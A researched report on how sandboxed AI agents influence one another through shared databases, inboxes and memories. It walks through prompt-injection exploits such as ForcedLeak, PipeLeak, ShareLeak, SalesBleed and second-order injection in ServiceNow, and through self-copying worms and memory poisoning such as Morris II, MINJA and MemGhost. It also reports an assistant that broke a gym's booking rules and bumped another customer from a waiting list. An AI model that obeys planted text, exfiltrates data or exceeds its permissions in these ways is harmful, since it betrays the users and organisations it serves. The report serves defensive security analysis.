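# How sandboxed AI agents affect each other through shared databases, inboxes and other systems

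## What a sandbox limits and what shared systems leave open

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, reading the results and acting again. A tool is any software that the model can operate by writing a request, such as a web search, a command line, an email account or a customer database. The program around the model runs each request and returns the result as text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that "agent" has no settled definition, but its working description is similar (a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user). Many agents also have a memory, meaning notes that they save during one task and load during a later one. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies, lists memory and outside data sources among the standard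 parts of such a system.

An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. One agent might answer customers' email while another follows up on unpaid invoices, and the two may never exchange a message.

Agents make mistakes, and outsiders try to trick them, so operators often confine each agent to a sandbox, a technical boundary that limits which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the software that surrounds language models, describes how coding agents like OpenAI's Codex run each task in its own cloud sandbox. Each sandbox has a separate snapshot of the files, restrictions on network use and a quota of computing resources, so one run cannot interfere with another.

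Customer databases, mailboxes, code repositories and many memory stores sit outside all of these sandboxes. When several agents can read or write one of these systems, it is a shared system, and its contents at a given moment are its shared state. A sandbox determines whether an agent can reach a shared system, but not how the agent's entries affect the next agent that reads them. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, therefore treats an agent's execution environment and its contact with other agents as two different boundaries.

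### Three isolation designs

A sandbox's limits apply whatever the model decides to do. *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explains how it confines three of its products and argues that the alternatives to sandboxes are weaker. Asking a person to approve each action works badly, because users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Training the model to resist manipulation works better but never completely. On one outside test, Claude Opus 4.7 held the attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) to about 0.1% for single attempts, and to 5–6% when attackers could adapt their approach over 100 attempts. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a piece of the same name, welcomed the article as an exception and complained that makers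 of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. A container gives a program its own files and processes, and software called gVisor shields the server's operating system from whatever runs inside. The files disappear when the session ends. This design keeps Claude away from the user's computer and protects Anthropic's infrastructure and other customers' sessions. It also means Claude has no lasting workspace and cannot open the user's own files.

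Claude Code, a programming tool, runs on the developer's machine and needs the files there. Anthropic first relied on approval requests, then added a sandbox built on operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandboxed agent can read files, but it can write only within the project's workspace and has no network access by default. Approval requests fell by 84%. By design, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce these limits, so persuasive planted text or a tired user can let a command run without them.

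Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not be able to judge a shell command, so Anthropic gave it the strongest boundary of the three, a full virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating-system kernel, file system and list of processes. The virtual machine can access only the folder the user picks and a settings folder on the user's computer. Passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Administrators can make a folder read-only, or let the agent edit files but not delete them.

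Anthropic has since loosened this design and moved parts of it out of the virtual machine. When the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product froze, so the company moved the agent's decision loop out and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the local connector programs that link Claude to other software, partly because some of them had to work with local processes such as databases. Isolation also meant that companies' own security software could no longer monitor what the agent was doing inside the virtual machine.

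By October 2026 most new Cowork sessions ran on Anthropic's servers instead. Felix Rieseberg of Anthropic attributed the move to complaints about disk space, battery life and work that stopped when the laptop closed (quoted in Willison 2026, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*). According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each cloud session gets a temporary sandbox that shares no state with any other. All its outgoing traffic passes through a checkpoint that the sandbox cannot reconfigure.

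### Permitted routes out

An agent that could reach nothing outside its sandbox would be safe but of little use, so sandboxes have settings that allow some access. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the controls in several coding agents and finds variations of this arrangement. Codex starts with the network switched off, and Claude Code's sandbox uses a list of permitted hosts. Cowork also had such a list, which had to include the address of Anthropic's own service because the product cannot work without calling it.

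In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an outsider could use this entry on the list to take a user's files. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) summarises the disclosure. The outsider's file, placed in the user's folder, contained hidden instructions and a key to the outsider's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account through Anthropic's file service. Every part of the sandbox worked as designed, and the checkpoint on outgoing traffic let the files through because their destination was on the list.

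Anthropic's engineers concluded that the list of permitted addresses is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a filter on destinations, which is how they had thought of it. Permission to reach an address is permission to use every function available there. Anthropic's service answers the model's requests, but it also accepts file uploads to any account whose key the caller holds, and nobody had meant to permit those uploads.

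Anthropic fixed this by adding a check inside the virtual machine that passes only requests carrying that machine's own session token, so requests using someone else's key are blocked. The check runs there because information about where the requests came from and what had handled them was available only inside the virtual machine. At the server, a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other program.

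The same lesson applies to a customer database, but the repair for the file service does not. The upload was detectable because it used the wrong key. An agent that writes a misleading entry into its employer's database uses its own valid credentials, at the right address, for a kind of operation it performs all day. Anthropic similarly observes that when planted text has steered an agent into leaking data, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Narrower permissions help, and the company notes that an organisation can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more widely than one that writes to live systems. But someone still has to update the records, and organisations increasingly use agents to do it.

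In the cloud version of Cowork, two sessions that share no files or processes can still work on the same mailbox and draw on the same memory. Anthropic's servers make the calls to connected services, so the access tokens never enter the sandbox and no agent can leak them from there, but an agent can still request the calls. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* says that a user's connectors stay linked from one session to the next, and that what comes up in a cloud task feeds a memory available to later tasks and chats.

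### How a record can mislead an agent

Suppose a wholesaler sells flour to a bakery and keeps one database record for the bakery, with an address, delivery days and a notes field. Separate agents for sales, billing and deliveries all use that record.

The bakery emails an order and, as a joke, adds a line asking any AI that reads it to reply in rhyme. If the sales agent replies in rhyme, the line is a prompt injection, meaning text that an agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the weakness to the fact that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. It compares prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. NIST calls an injection direct when the model's own user supplies the text and indirect when the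 text comes from a third party's document, message or web page. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "agent hijacking" for cases where an indirect injection makes an agent take harmful actions.

Suppose the sales agent ignores the joke but copies the email into the notes field. Two weeks later, the billing agent opens the record, reads the notes and sends an invoice in verse. This is a stored prompt injection, which stays in a system until an agent reads the record. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares it to stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker saves malicious code on a website and it later runs in other visitors' browsers. Whoever planted the text may no longer be involved by then, and need not know which agent will read it or for what task. A summary can also change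 an instruction's wording but preserve its effect.

Data poisoning can mislead an agent without giving it any instruction. Suppose a rival falsely tells the wholesaler that the bakery now closes on Thursdays, and someone updates the record. The delivery agent then cancels the Thursday van, which would be the right decision if the record were true. NIST uses "data poisoning" for tampering with the data that developers train a model on, and lists the nearest equivalent for a deployed system under "knowledge base poisoning". For agents that share a database, the relevant kind of poisoning is placing false or harmful entries in the working data, where others will later rely on them.

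In the last variant, everyone is honest. Painters block the bakery's front door for a week, and the delivery agent notes that goods should go to the back. The note is true and useful, but it is still there three months later, when another agent books a lorry too wide for the back lane. This kind of harm, caused by a stored entry that was correct and harmless where it was written, is called contamination. A similar problem arises when agents condense their notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' saved notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had.

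These differences affect which defences work. A filter that looks for instructions might catch the request for rhyme, but it would miss the notes about the closing day and the back door, which contain no instructions. Checking provenance could expose the closing-day note if the record shows that the news did not come from the bakery. It would not help with the back-door note, which was accurate and came from a trusted agent.

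### Four steps from an entry to an action

The verse invoice, the cancelled van and the stuck lorry each came about when an agent or an outsider wrote something, the shared system stored it, and another agent read it and acted on it. Researchers found a flaw in Salesforce's customer database that allowed the same sequence, starting with hidden instructions in a sales lead. Xie and colleagues divide stored injections into almost the same stages (injection, persistence, incorporation and activation). Lin and colleagues use write, store, retrieve and execute, with further phases for spreading an entry and for removing it.

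Each step of the attack can succeed or fail separately. Xie and colleagues measured how often each step succeeded in 486 test cases set in a simulated shop, a travel service and a finance service. An agent first received a request containing the planted text and had the chance to save it. The researchers then ended the session, kept only the saved state and gave a new session an innocent request. On average across five models, the agents saved the planted text in 77% of cases. The later session loaded it in 86% of those cases, and the text changed the outcome in 65% of the cases where it was loaded. The overall attack success rate was 42%.

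The two models had opposite weaknesses that the averages don't show. In the shop, GLM-5.1 saved the planted content only 37% of the time, but acted on it every time a later session loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller and older model, saved it 96% of the time and acted on it in about 40% of the cases where it came up again. A model that is careful about what it saves is evidently not always careful about acting on what it reads. A fleet in which Llama wrote the saved state and GLM read it could combine both weaknesses, although the benchmark tested each model only with its own saved state.

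### The private-copy test

Some failures that pass through a shared database are not caused by the sharing. Sharing is the cause only if the failure would not have happened had each agent had its own private copy of the system. Each copy would start with the same contents as the original and keep receiving what its own agent writes and what outsiders send, but not what other agents write.

If each agent had its own private copy of the database, the sales agent would still have replied in rhyme, because it read the bakery's joke in the email itself. The billing agent would not have written its invoice in verse, because it saw the joke only after the sales agent copied it into the shared notes, and its private copy would not have included that note. If the bakery had instead typed the joke into a web form that fed every copy directly, the billing agent would have written the verse even without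 a shared database.

A failure that still occurs when each agent has a private copy of the shared system is a single-agent failure. No other agent's actions can affect the one that failed, so the cause must lie in that agent, its permissions or what it received from outside. Testing that agent alone in its sandbox could in principle have revealed the problem. The same test would miss a failure that disappears with private copies, because that failure depends on another agent's entry.

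By this standard, the leak from Cowork was a single-agent failure, because it would have happened the same way if no other agent had existed. It involved one agent, one folder and one outsider's file, and the data left the sandbox by a permitted route.

Whether isolating an agent's memory prevents a failure can depend on what counts as one agent. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, notes that a single system saved in one session misled it in the next. Giving that system a private copy of its memory would not help, because both sessions would still use the copy. The failure would go away if the operator treated each session as a separate agent and gave it a fresh sandbox, so that the second session no longer inherited the first one's notes.

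Private copies can help diagnose failures but would seldom work as a remedy. For example, if a wholesaler's billing agent never received a customer's new address from the sales agent's records, it would soon send invoices to the wrong place. The same six-agency guidance recommends isolating agents to limit the damage when one fails, but it also expects agents to rely on each other's output. It warns that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first.

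In some incidents, the agent's misbehaviour doesn't depend on a shared system, but the harm to others does. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a press report about an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant reserved classes further ahead than the gym's rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. With a private copy of the booking system, it would presumably have broken the same rules, but the other customer would have kept their place on the list.

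## A malicious sales lead in a customer database: Salesforce Agentforce

The bakery example closely resembles a real case in which the planted text was a request for customer data instead of a rhyme. Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of customers and possible customers. Its Agentforce platform lets companies build agents that work with those records. In July 2025 the security firm Noma found that a stranger could use a public web form to leave instructions in the database, which an agent would later follow and send data to the stranger. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak.

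### From a web form to an image request

A sales lead is a record of someone who might buy something. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature gives a company a form for its website or conference stand, and saves each submission in the customer database as a new lead. Most fields on the form hold 40 or 80 characters, but *ForcedLeak* (Noma, 2025) found that the description field holds 42,000, enough for an attacker to include instructions for an AI agent.

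Noma's researchers switched the feature on and submitted a lead with instructions in its description. These included some harmless questions and a request for the email addresses of the company's leads. The lead was stored in the database like any other enquiry. The researchers then posed as an employee and asked the agent to check that lead, answer the person's questions and draft a reply. The agent opened the record and treated the description as part of its task. It looked up the email addresses and put them into its answer as part of an image's web address. When the software tried to load the image, it sent the email addresses to Noma's server.

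Salesforce had a safeguard against this, a content security policy, which lists the domains from which a page may load images. But Salesforce had let the registration of one listed domain lapse. Noma bought the domain for $5, and the policy still allowed images from it.

Noma wrote the employee's request to resemble ordinary office work, but its wording helped the attack by telling the agent to answer whatever the lead asked. An agent doing this job has to let a stranger's text influence what it does to some extent, but this one answered questions that the stranger had no right to ask. Noma had also found that the agent would answer a general-knowledge question about mixing colours, which suggested that its operator had set few limits on what it would discuss.

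### A delay and a different reader

A person filling in the form has no account and cannot see any other lead, but the agent can query all of them. Once the agent reads the attacker's text, the attacker can use that access.

Storing the text also makes it look more trustworthy. An unknown visitor submitted it, but the agent reads it from the company's CRM, in the same format as leads that staff entered.

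Noma warns that planted text can remain inactive until a routine request triggers it. This delay makes the attack harder to notice and trace. Someone monitoring the system would see only a long message from a possible customer and, later, an employee asking the agent about a lead. To connect the two events, which may be weeks apart, an investigator would need a record of what the agent had read. A software update does not remove text already in the database, so Noma advised companies to search their existing leads for suspicious instructions as well as applying Salesforce's changes.

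In Xie and colleagues' experiment, an agent could stop the attack by not saving the planted text. Web-to-Lead, by contrast, saves every submission automatically, so a cautious model could resist only when it read the lead.

### The comparison with stored cross-site scripting

Xie and colleagues' comparison with stored cross-site scripting fits ForcedLeak closely. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker might put a small program in a review on a shop's website. When a logged-in customer opens the page, the browser cannot tell the shop's code from the attacker's, so it runs both. The attacker's program can then act with that customer's login. In ForcedLeak, the lead corresponds to the review and the agent to the browser.

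Andy Bennett, head of security at Apollo Information Systems, also drew the comparison in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, although Bennett's description of an attacker "tricking a database" fits SQL injection better. Cross-site scripting is the more useful parallel here because the database works correctly, storing the text and returning it unchanged, and the harm occurs in the program that reads it.

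The parallel does not extend to repairs. Code in a web page has a fixed grammar, so a site can convert the few characters that mark the start of code before it displays a review, and the browser then shows the code as text instead of running it. Ordinary language has no characters that mark the start of an instruction, so the same words, such as "Send me the price list", can be an instruction from a sales manager or data in a lead.

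Content security policies began as a second defense for websites, to limit the damage from any script that got past the first. Agentforce had no reliable first defense, so it relied much more on its list of trusted domains, and one lapsed domain registration was enough to make that list ineffective.

A language model is also less predictable than a browser, which runs a stored script whenever it can. In Xie and colleagues' tests, agents sometimes loaded planted text without acting on it. This makes an attack less certain to work, but an agent that ignores a malicious lead once may still obey it later.

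### Demonstrated theft and possible victims

Noma demonstrated the theft of leads' email addresses in its own test set-up. Its report says an attacker might also reach sales plans, internal messages and connected systems, or alter records, but the demonstration did not include these. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* also describes what attackers could have done, and notes that Noma had recently raised $100 million for its own agent security platform. The flaw's severity score was 9.4 out of 10, revised from 9.1 according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The score rates how bad an attack could be, whether or not one has occurred.

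Neither Noma nor Salesforce named a company that had lost data this way. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the leak would have looked like an image loading from a trusted domain. But an attacker using this route would have needed to own the lapsed domain, which was still for sale when Noma looked, so earlier use seems unlikely.

### What Salesforce's fix changed

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce took back the lapsed domain and, from 8 September, made Agentforce and its Einstein AI service enforce a list of trusted web addresses. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

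These changes restricted where an agent's output could send data, but the agent still read strangers' text alongside its employer's instructions. Salesforce was fairly open about this. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News (2025), it described the address list as a further layer of defence "after a successful prompt injection". It told Infosecurity Magazine that the released patches prevent output to untrusted addresses, and called prompt injection "a complex and evolving area".

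A list of allowed addresses can fail in more than one way. The Cowork leak used an unintended function at an address that Anthropic still owned, whereas in ForcedLeak the address had changed owners. Stricter enforcement helps only as long as someone keeps checking who owns each listed domain and what it accepts.

Itay Ravia, head of the research group Aim Labs, told The Hacker News that the weakness was endemic to agents that fetch stored documents to answer a request, and he expected more such flaws. Aim Labs had earlier disclosed EchoLeak, a similar leak from Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

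### PipeLeak, ShareLeak and SalesBleed

On 15 April 2026 another security firm, Capsule, published an attack on Agentforce called PipeLeak, which began with the same kind of form. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), an employee asked the agent to review a lead. The agent followed the instructions in the lead, fetched many other leads and emailed them to an outside address. Salesforce's new limits covered web addresses, but the agent sent the leads with its authorised email tool. The employee saw no sign that the data had been sent. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, said in VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) that the testers never reached a limit on how much the agent would send.

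Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the email route "configuration-specific", because customers could choose to have a person approve such actions. Paz objected that an agent whose every operation needs approval is "just a human clicking through the agent's actions". That is a fair objection to approving everything, but requiring approval only for outgoing email would interrupt people much less. Salesforce soon fixed the specific scenario and made human confirmation the default when agents send email, according to Claw Times. Confirmation is still a limited safeguard, because Anthropic found that users tend to approve almost every request.

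Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, concerned Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. The attacker filled in the comment field of a public form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists, with text that imitated a system message. Copilot Studio joined the comment directly to the agent's instructions. The agent then collected customer data from connected SharePoint lists and emailed it out through Outlook. Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious but did not stop it. A separate tool for preventing data loss did not react because the agent had permission to send email through Outlook.

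Capsule found this flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. VentureBeat's article describes the leak during Capsule's tests of the flaw and gives no example of one after the patch. Its headline could suggest that the patch failed to stop the leak, which is what Claw Times reported. Microsoft also gave the flaw an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule called that "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. When Capsule disclosed PipeLeak, Salesforce had not published an entry or an advisory for it.

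There is again no evidence of victims. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, states that attackers exploited both flaws, but it names no victim and seems to report Capsule's demonstrations as real thefts. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's status for the Copilot Studio flaw as "Not Exploited", and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that the US cyber security agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Like Noma, Capsule had something to sell, and it announced its $7 million of funding on the day it published its findings.

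In September 2026, Zenity Labs disclosed another set of weaknesses in Agentforce, called SalesBleed. The malicious instructions again arrived through Web-to-Lead, and they took effect when an employee asked the AI to process the record, according to *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026). Nobody had to click a link. This time the data left through DNS, the directory that computers use to turn a site's name into a numerical address, according to *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026). Looking up a name can carry data to whoever runs that part of the directory. Salesforce has fixed these weaknesses too.

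Within a year, researchers got data out of Agentforce through an image address, an email and a DNS lookup, each time starting from a public lead form. Each fix addressed one route, but the underlying class of flaw remained. PromptArmor similarly points out that Salesforce's control on web addresses covers only one channel and leaves the agent's use of tools to other defences.

Paz names three conditions that together make an agent exploitable: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison, in a note also titled *ForcedLeak*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Salesforce's fixes addressed the third condition. The other two are hard to remove from a sales agent because its job is to read enquiries from strangers and compare them with customer records. Rules on data flow could allow both but restrict what the agent may send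 once it has read a stranger's text.

### One agent was enough

ForcedLeak would have happened the same way if every agent in the company had its own private copy of the CRM. The web form is an outside source, so it would have fed the malicious lead into each copy. The employee's agent would have read the lead and looked up the email addresses in its own copy, then sent them out. The same is true of PipeLeak, and of ShareLeak if each agent had its own copy of the SharePoint lists.

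All three failures involved a single agent, and a company could have found them by testing one agent with a malicious form submission, as Noma and Capsule did. Sandboxing the agent doesn't replace that test, because a sales agent has to read the CRM and send email to do its job. These cases show that a shared system can store an outsider's instructions and later deliver them to an agent with more access, but they provide no evidence that the instructions then spread to another agent.

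SalesBleed came somewhat closer to spreading. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, reports that an attacker could also make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat service. A deceptive message from the company's own agent may well persuade people who would ignore the same message from a stranger. The harm depended on Slack being shared, because if the agent had been using a private copy, it would have written the same message but no colleague would have seen it. However, those at risk in this scenario were people, not other agents.

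### A recruited agent in ServiceNow

In November 2025, AppOmni, which secures business software, described a case in which one agent did bring in another. ServiceNow sells software for handling work such as IT support requests, and its Now Assist product includes agents that can find each other and request help. Aaron Costello of AppOmni found that an attacker could hide an instruction in a data field that one of these agents would later read. That agent could then enlist others on its team, according to a report reposted by MEXC. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* adds that an agent with few permissions could recruit one with more. The attacker could then steal data, alter records or gain wider access.

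Costello called this second-order prompt injection. AppOmni found that it worked even with ServiceNow's protection features switched on. The attack relied on default settings, which many customers may not have known about, that put agents into teams and let them discover each other. The software was working as configured, and The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI". AppOmni presented the finding as a risk to customers and did not report a break-in. It also has a commercial interest, since it launched a product that month to block such attacks on Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025).

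In the wholesaler example, the billing agent wrote its invoice in verse because it read what the sales agent had saved. In the ServiceNow attack, the stored text had to mislead only the first agent, which then passed work to the second through the platform's own feature for cooperation between agents. The second agent did not have to open the record with the hidden instruction.

Giving each ServiceNow agent a private copy of the records would therefore not have prevented the recruitment. If the attacker's text came from outside, it would have reached the first agent's copy, and that agent could still have called the second. The second could still have leaked data from its own copy, though any records it altered would have been wrong only in that copy. This was still not a single-agent failure, because the first agent needed another agent's permissions to do the damage. The private-copy test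 identifies single-agent failures only when agents can affect each other only through the shared system. ServiceNow's agents could also call each other, so a full test would have to block those calls too.

To address that direct connection, AppOmni recommends that companies supervise agents, switch off the setting that lets them act without approval, and keep agents with different duties apart. An agent that reads text from outsiders could then no longer call on one that can change permissions. However, the two could still work on the same records, so the second could read whatever the first wrote there.

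## Poisoned memories and instructions that copy themselves: the attack experiments

The planted text in the ServiceNow attack misled only one agent, which then called on another. Planted text can also spread without such calls if each agent that reads it copies it to a place where another agent will read it. Since 2024, security researchers have built texts that spread this way. Others have shown that a false entry in a shared memory can mislead agents in other people's sessions without copying itself. The researchers did nearly all of this work in simulations or on their own test accounts.

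### Text that agents pass on: Morris II and Prompt Infection

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described an attack on email assistants called Morris II, after the Morris worm of 1988, which copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. In one experiment, the assistant saved incoming mail in a database and, when drafting a reply, loaded the saved messages that seemed most relevant. This technique, retrieval-augmented generation, is common in agents that work with large collections of documents. Anyone who knew the user's address could therefore put text where the model would later read it.

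When the model loaded the planted email while drafting a reply, it copied the planted text into the reply, along with personal details from the user's other mail. The recipient's assistant saved that reply, and the process could repeat without anyone clicking anything. The researchers tested Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that also handles images. They used their own mail and an email program they had written, because they did not want to release a working worm.

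A revised version of the paper, from January 2025, used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose mail is a standard research dataset. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. In one configuration, about one in five of the assistants' messages compromised a new assistant. The researchers also tested a chain of 20 successive transfers from one assistant to the next. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text kept copying itself and doing its damage almost every time, while with Gemini 1.5 Pro the success rate fell to 64%. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones.

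Morris II used a simple set-up, and *AgentWorm* (2026), which attacks the popular open-source assistant OpenClaw, dismisses experiments of this kind as "toy sandboxes". Morris II still differs from the Salesforce cases because, although each assistant had its own database of mail, they all shared the mail system that carried one assistant's reply to the next. If each assistant had used a private copy of that system, the attacker's email would still have misled the first assistant and caused the first leak, a single-agent failure, but it would not have spread to the others.

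*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied agents that work together on one task. The first agent read a document, email or web page containing the planted text, and the others, with roles such as strategist, editor and writer, worked on its output in turn. In one version every agent saw the full message history, and in another each saw only part of what its predecessors had written. Attacks succeeded about 20% less often with partial histories, because a single agent could break the chain by failing to pass the text on. Text that did not copy itself rarely got past the second agent when histories were partial.

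Attacks succeeded more often with GPT-4o than with the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When an attack on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored the malicious instructions, whereas GPT-3.5 more often copied them incorrectly or made some other error. GPT-4o was apparently better at recognising attacks and, once misled, at carrying them out.

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a town of up to 50 agents that met in random pairs and talked. Each agent had its own memory and loaded only the three entries that scored highest for relevance, recency and importance. When the planted text got a top score for importance, it reached everyone in a town of ten within about five rounds, and everyone in a town of 50 within about eleven. When GPT-4o scored the text on its merits, the score was about 2 out of 10. Other memories then outranked the text, and it stopped spreading after three rounds.

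Simple defences worked well only in combination. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it cut the attack success rate by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to alter the user's request brought the rate down to 3%, and combining the label with special marks around other agents' text stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones might get past these defences.

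### One memory for several users: MINJA and MURMUR

If several users share one agent's memory, the victim's session reads from the same store that the attacker's session writes to, so the attacker's text doesn't need to travel. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an attack called MINJA. The agents saved users' questions with the reasoning that led to each answer. When a new question came in, the agent loaded the most similar past records as examples to follow. The attacker was an ordinary user who could ask questions and read the answers but could not edit the memory or anyone else's questions.

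In the medical version, the attacker's questions left records that falsely linked one patient to another. When someone later asked an ordinary question about the first patient's prescription, the agent loaded those records, followed their reasoning and looked up the second patient instead, a mistake that could be fatal.

The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in agents that searched hospital databases, shopped online or answered exam questions. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the intended false reasoning. The attack success rate on later questions averaged 76.8%, ranging from 57% on one of the two hospital databases to 99% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Except in the exam agent, performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, so routine checks would probably not have revealed the attack.

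These memories were small, with at most four records to start, and the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions for every 30 or 50 from other users. On the hospital database where the attack worked least often, its success rate fell from 69% with 25 harmless questions to 31% with 100. The rate stayed above 80% on the other hospital database and in the shop. Harmless records seem to weaken the attack only when they resemble the victim's question closely enough for the agent to load them instead of the false ones.

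Screening the questions was not very effective either. GPT-4o, asked to flag anything potentially risky, caught 123 of 135 malicious questions for one hospital database, but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shop, it missed more than half of the attacks.

MINJA is a clear case of harm caused by sharing. Technically, it involved only one agent, but each user's sessions can count as a separate agent, as in Xie and colleagues' experiment. If each user had a private copy of the memory, the attacker's questions would have misled only the attacker. An attacker could still take over someone else's account, as Dong and colleagues point out, but that would require a separate and harder break-in. Lin and colleagues describe a related problem without any planted text, in which an agent with a pooled memory retrieves one user's entries and discloses them to another. In experiments with synthetic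 users, dividing up the memory or checking who owned each entry blocked such leaks.

Sessions share even more when several people use an agent in the same group chat. *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studies such agents, for example in Slack or Discord. Before acting for anyone, the agent reads the whole conversation, including other members' unrelated requests. The attacker is a group member who posts what looks like a helpful rule. The attack succeeds if the agent later applies that rule while working for another member.

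Defences against prompt injection are poorly suited to this problem because the text comes from a legitimate user whose instructions the agent should follow. The agent errs by applying one user's instructions to another user's task.

Patlan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and three sizes of GPT-4.1 on flight bookings, office work and Slack tasks, with 495 combinations of task and attack. They report high success rates and effects that persisted across several tasks. They also attacked two real products on their own Discord server. Continua, an assistant for group chats, put the attacker's link into another user's reminder, and ElizaOS, a platform for building agents, transferred real cryptocurrency to another user's account.

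Giving each user a private copy of the conversation would have prevented both, but it would defeat the purpose of a group chat. As a compromise, Patlan and colleagues suggest sorting users into groups by task so that one group's messages are less likely to affect another's work. They present this as a first step, not a complete defence.

### False memories in personal assistants

Researchers in 2026 looked more closely at how an outsider gets a false entry into an agent's memory, and they tested assistants that people run. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and a similar assistant called Hermes. Each case contained planted text in a source such as a web page, email or file. The researchers checked whether the assistant saved the false entry and whether a later session acted on it.

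On average, OpenClaw saved the entry in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, the entry affected a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

Both assistants ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so this gap must come from the software around the model. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Saving and loading more can help an agent with long tasks, so a developer who tries to make an assistant more useful may also make it easier to poison.

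Dash and colleagues also tried four existing filters for prompt injection. The best detected 84% of the attacks that contained explicit instructions or other obvious signs, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary information, such as a false network policy. The tests were somewhat artificial. In tasks involving email, Slack and the web, the researchers gave the planted text directly to the model, labeled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

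*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a real mail server and reported much higher success rates. In its attack, MemGhost, a stranger sends the user one email and gets no feedback. The attack counts as a success only if the assistant saves a false memory from the email, says nothing that would alert the user, and acts on the memory in a new session. Across 56 test cases, it succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% of the time against an assistant built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

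These figures are not directly comparable with those of Dash and colleagues, because the models differed and Zhang and colleagues optimised their emails for this purpose. They do show that a newer model is not necessarily safe. The researchers assume that users don't routinely read their assistant's saved memory, which seems realistic. An assistant may also check the inbox on a schedule while its user is away, leaving no conversation in which the user could notice something odd.

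Neither experiment involved a shared memory, and Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude that case, so these were single-agent failures. But an agent this easy to mislead may well save the same false entry to a memory that a whole fleet uses, where other agents would find it among the notes saved by the rest of the fleet.

### How well warnings stop the spread

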